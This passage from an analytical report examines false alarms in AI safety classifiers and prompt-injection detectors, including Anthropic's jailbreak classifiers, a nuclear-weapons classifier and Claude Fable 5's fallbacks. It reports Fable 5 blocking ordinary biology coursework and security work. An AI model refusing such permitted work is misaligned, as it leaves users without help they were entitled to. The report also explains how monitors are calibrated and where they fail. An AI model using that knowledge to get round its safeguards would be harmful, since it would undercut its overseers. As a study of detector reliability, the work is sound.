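| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The second and third rows are the best available evidence for pairing. Both versions received the same number of extra clean examples, but the twins removed far more false alarms. They helped little with look-alikes, because a probe can tell an attacked moment from its twin by the attack's formatting, without learning whether the text inside is harmful.

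The benefit is less clear in applications that the probes never saw in training. A probe trained with twins, look-alikes and unformatted attacks flagged 6% of twins, compared with 70% for a standard probe, but it also caught fewer unformatted attacks (58%, compared with 95%). When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe stopped a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the twin-trained probe stopped 74%. At a threshold that strict, most clean twins score too low to be flagged. Pairing may therefore matter most to developers who have no traffic from their own product to use in setting a threshold.

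### The passage that nobody rewrote

In *BrowseSafe++*, the paired copies differ in more than the attack. Claude Haiku rewrote the long passages around the injection but not the injection itself, so a detector could learn to flag any passage that doesn't sound like Claude Haiku. This is a version of the style shortcut, and pairing strengthens it by removing the competing cues. Real brand names and web addresses could also give an injection away, since the text around it should contain only invented ones. A detector that relied on these cues would raise many false alarms on ordinary websites, where people wrote many of the passages and the brands are real. The published tests can't reveal the problem because their benign pages went through the same rewriting.

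Older research on paired text shows that classifiers learn to rely on whatever differs within the pairs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the opinion. One classifier trained on original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After training on both, it correctly classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited reviews.

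The results were worse in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), which tested detectors of sexism and hate speech trained on such pairs. The detectors missed less abuse, but in seven of eight comparisons they flagged more harmless text, much of it containing words for women or minorities. For one sexism detector, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 37%. A likely reason is that many of the edits had changed those words, which taught the detectors to rely on them.

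Training on only one kind of edit can also make a model worse at handling other kinds. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on pairs that differed only by inserted words scored 55.0% on examples where the edit changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for models trained on ordinary examples. All the pairs in *BrowseSafe++* differ by an inserted passage.

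One remedy, suggested by the look-alikes, would be to give the benign copy a harmless passage from a real website in the place where the attacked copy has its injection. Like the injection, this passage would be left unrewritten. The two passages would then differ in purpose, but Claude Haiku would have written neither. Harmless instructions and quoted attacks would be good choices. They could come from the pages that the six votes rejected, after the same privacy checks as the injections.

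### Why the rates don't describe ordinary browsing

Every production page in the benchmark had matched a pattern or triggered a classifier before being rewritten. Most pages that people visit contain nothing so suspicious, so false alarms could be rarer in ordinary browsing than in the test. But they could also be more common, because the detector's benign examples include little human-written prose. As on PIDS-Bench, a low false-alarm rate on one kind of benign text does not guarantee a low rate on another.

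Half of the test pages contain an injection, which is also unrealistic for ordinary browsing. With the detector's error rates on HTML, almost 99% of its flags on this test are correct. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in a crawl of 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. If the error rates were the same there, the detector would raise about 13,500 false alarms and 8 correct flags per million pages. The search could find only injections that used phrases on its list, so real injections are probably more common, but even if there were ten times as many, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

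Perplexity could measure the missing rate by running the detector on a random sample of unedited pages its agent reads and having people label whatever it flags. The company would not need to publish the pages, so it could skip most of the rewriting that makes the benchmark less realistic.

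## What deployed detectors did on real traffic

Anthropic trained detectors largely on model-written text, ran them on its customers' conversations, and published the kind of figures that Perplexity's benchmark lacks. However, it rarely reports how many flags were wrong.

### A low average and a high rate in one field

Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The system refused 19 more of them with the classifiers than without, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. With so few cases, the range of error is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

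The researchers also tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. They used a language model to find conversations that ask for chemistry information, and drew the queries from those it identified with at least 99% confidence. Claude refused 3.6% of the queries, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The researchers prompted the model only to find chemistry conversations, not to exclude harmful ones, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

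The last two tests used exam questions. MMLU includes chemistry at roughly school and college level, while GPQA has graduate-level questions.

| Test text | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refused |
| Chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4% more blocked |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% flagged |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% flagged |

A detector can have a flag rate of 26% in one field and still average 0.38% overall, because the average weights each field by its share of traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is about graduate-level chemistry, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five such conversations, and the detector would flag one or two of them. This would add only 0.026 percentage points to the average, too little to notice, but a chemist who asks such questions all day would lose about a quarter of the answers.

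The 26% isn't an estimate for working chemists either. Exam questions use a lot of technical vocabulary in a few lines and don't show who is asking or why. The WildChat queries are real, but many of them may be homework.

Sharma and colleagues think the errors on GPQA mainly reflect the classifiers' limited ability to understand difficult chemistry. Their tests support this view, since larger classifiers generally flagged fewer GPQA questions when robustness was fixed at 20%. But the finished system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in its main test, and the trend may be weaker at such a strict setting.

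Another possible explanation is the training data. Most entries under harmless chemistry on Anthropic's permitted list concern household products, school lessons and familiar industries, such as cosmetics, fireworks and soap. Only a few, such as chromatography and nanomaterials, are near the level of GPQA. A generator working from this list would write many benign examples that resemble MMLU questions but few that resemble GPQA questions. The result on size doesn't rule this out, because a larger classifier might do better despite the same gap in its training data.

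Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes retraining a classifier on model-written variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on GPQA biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. InjecGuard's generated attacks had a similar side effect on sentences with trigger words. Anthropic proposed generating more harmless text about advanced biology, which it expected would probably reverse the increase on GPQA, but the report doesn't include results for this.

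### What calibration on real text contributes

A developer who sets the threshold on real conversations largely decides the flag rate in advance. If the threshold were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, even a detector that assigned random scores would flag about 0.1% of any other traffic, and it would catch only 0.1% of harmful requests. A low flag rate after calibration is therefore weak evidence of good training data. The training data affect how many harmful requests the detector catches at that threshold and which benign ones it flags.

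Sharma and colleagues calibrated their 2025 system on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals. They allowed the whole system to refuse at most 5% of single-message WildChat queries. Its refusal rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. Within these limits, they chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks. The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai is close to the limit for longer conversations, so much of that result comes from how they set the thresholds.

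The successor had a stricter target of 0.1% on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, all trained on synthetic data in much the same way.

| Design | Main change | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for inputs and another for outputs | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the user's message | 0.038% |
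| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, both built on newer models | 0.036% |
| Production grade | A probe on the main model's internal state replaces the small classifier and contributes to the final score | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores live traffic without blocking anything. It ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

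Cunningham and colleagues contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but most of the drop came before any change in architecture, since their version of the old design was already down to 0.073%. The stricter calibration is the most likely cause. Differences in traffic and in how the researchers counted refusals may also have contributed. Broader coverage can't explain the drop, because the newer classifiers also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which should raise the flag rate if anything.

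Comparing the first two designs best shows the effect of architecture. The second used the same kind of input classifier and the same calibration target as the first, but its classifier also read the model's answer. The refusal rate roughly halved, and robustness improved. However, the two systems guarded different Claude models, so their users may have asked for different things.

The newer base models in the cascade barely changed the refusal rate, which is unsurprising given that the developers reset the threshold each time. The production system refused slightly more than the two designs before it, but it was more robust and needed much less computation, at 3.5% of the last generation's overhead compared with 27.8% for the cascade.

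All four rates are below the 0.1% target, so WildChat was a cautious stand-in for Anthropic's average traffic, even though it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Calibrating to such a low rate needs a large sample. Only about ten in 10,000 conversations score above the threshold, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Calibrating on average traffic doesn't equalize error rates across fields. With each classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers compared with it. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the numbers, and they report no GPQA results for the new systems. Unlike domain-adversarial training, which uses real text to change what the detector learns, calibration uses it only to set the threshold.

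### What synthetic training contributes

The most direct evidence is still Anthropic's experiment, in which removing the generated harmless examples lowered robustness. Two comparisons by Sharma and colleagues add some evidence about real traffic.

One comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no special training. The researchers gave it written instructions, in one variant with 32 examples, and had it judge the same conversations. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks and caused the smallest rise in refusals on Claude.ai. Training on the mostly synthetic data therefore seems to have improved both rates, which moving a threshold can't do. But the data also included generated harmful examples and benign text from contractors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic benign examples.

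The other comparison is with an early prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because its developers had put robustness first. When they applied their later methods to the same broad range of weapons, the rate fell to about 1.74%. Raising the threshold alone would have lowered the rate that much, but it would also have let more attacks through. The later version instead stopped more of a sample of old attacks than the prototype did, although the test favored it because people had written those attacks against the prototype. The classifiers probably got better at separating harmful from harmless traffic, but the longer list of harmless topics was only one of several changes, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to it.

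Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the training text further by including data that better represent production traffic and by generating examples near the boundary between allowed and blocked content.

### A nuclear classifier that made no false alarms until it met the news

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The classifier allows an unusually direct comparison between a synthetic test and live use.

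The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. On the synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

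Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were benign, but these percentages imply an answer. If a share p of the prompts was concerning, then

0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962,

so p is about 73%, and about 27% of the prompts were benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the percentages refer to a set of about that size, there were roughly 80 benign prompts.

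Zero errors in 80 attempts is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a false positive rate as high as 3.7%, the solution to (1 − f)^80 = 0.05. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of such prompts would pass this test without an error about 45% of the time. These numbers are inferred from rounded percentages, and the limit applies only to new prompts generated in the same way. If the developers had refined the classifier on the prompts used in the test, the limit would be too low even for those new prompts.

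Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. The news raised P_k, the share of traffic in a region where the flag rate e_k was already high. Prompts generated to represent energy, medicine and policy could easily miss that region. A sample of real conversations from a quieter month could miss it too, so calibration on real text also goes out of date.

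A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, also affected what happened to these conversations. It classed them as harmless. Anthropic considers the classifier successful in live use, where it also caught test prompts from staff who didn't know it was running. But the company doesn't report the number of false alarms or the number of conversations checked, so readers can't compare a live false-alarm rate with the zero above.

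It is also unclear whether synthetic examples were used to train this classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to "train and test" it. Anthropic's own account mentions them only in connection with validation and the refinement that followed, and FedScoop also describes them as validation data, generated to protect users' privacy. Axios also describes the NNSA's list of indicators as a list of synthetic prompts, which suggests a misunderstanding. The case is therefore good evidence about the limits of synthetic benign examples as a test, but not about what happens when a detector trains on them.

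### Biologists and security researchers blocked by Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

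In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous user measured false positives on ordinary coursework by sending 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

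Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on the mix of subjects the tester chose. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large for that.

Professionals reported similar problems. An immunologist wrote that the word "cancer" triggered the safeguards, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. SC Media reported a complaint from IBM's head of offensive security research that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. The testing company Vals AI saw almost every biology and security question refused, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

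That last result seems to contradict the zero for computer security in the table. This is probably because MMLU tests knowledge of concepts, while Vals AI tests practical work. If so, exam questions can understate the false alarms in a field as well as overstate them.

Many of the biology blocks were deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A blocked question about giraffes is a false positive if the classifier's purpose is to stop weapons research, but a correct decision if the policy is to block nearly all biology. Better benign training examples can't remove blocks that the policy requires.

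In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This is the closest published evidence of how a better list of harmless topics affects a product, assuming a model wrote the new data, as in Anthropic's published method. But the company also narrowed the policy at the same time, so some of the reduction must come from allowing requests it previously meant to block, and the rest from a classifier that makes finer distinctions. Anthropic doesn't separate the two. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure.

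According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5's classifiers read files, web search results, connected accounts and the model's memory of earlier conversations as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Synthetic negatives that consist only of user messages don't cover these other sources.

### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

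In SecurityBrief, a security practitioner described Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 as "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported many more blocks than that on legitimate work. Anthropic had published a flag rate, which includes correct flags. With b again for the harmful share of traffic, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the flag rate is

F = br + (1 − b)f.

Detectors with the same flag rate F can therefore differ greatly in how many of their flags are wrong. At F = 0.05% and 95% recall, 62% of flags are wrong if 0.02% of traffic is harmful, and 98% are wrong if 0.001% is harmful. The developer has to label a sample of flagged conversations to find out which case applies.

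A flag rate is still useful because f can't be much higher than F when harmful traffic is rare. The 0.38-point figure for the 2025 system doesn't limit f in this way, because it omits conversations that the classifier flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

A session counts as flagged if any of its requests is flagged, so the rate per session can be much higher than the rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and flags occurred independently, a 5% rate per session would correspond to only 0.26% per request. Flags probably cluster, though, since someone who asks one question about viruses tends to ask another. The average across sessions also hides differences between users. If 2% of sessions involved security work and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

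Flag rates can fall even when the classifier hasn't changed, because users stop sending benign requests that are likely to be flagged. Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and tells security users to expect frequent fallbacks. People who follow that advice take those requests elsewhere. Shadow deployment avoids part of this problem because the system under test doesn't block anyone, but users may already have adapted to earlier safeguards.

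Developers choose which of these numbers to publish and have reasons to choose favorable ones. Sharma and colleagues, to their credit, included the 26.05% on GPQA, which makes their system look worse. Other reports are less complete. Anthropic gave a percentage for the fall in biology fallbacks but no starting rate, and it described one kind of false alarm from the nuclear classifier but gave no count of false alarms. User complaints are selective in the other direction, because people seldom post about requests that went through, so they can show that a kind of error exists but not how common it is.

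Anthropic seems to have better numbers than these. Its help page lists biology, model copying and frontier AI development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The company must have estimated the rate in each category to rank them, but the page doesn't include the estimates. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, but didn't give a rate.
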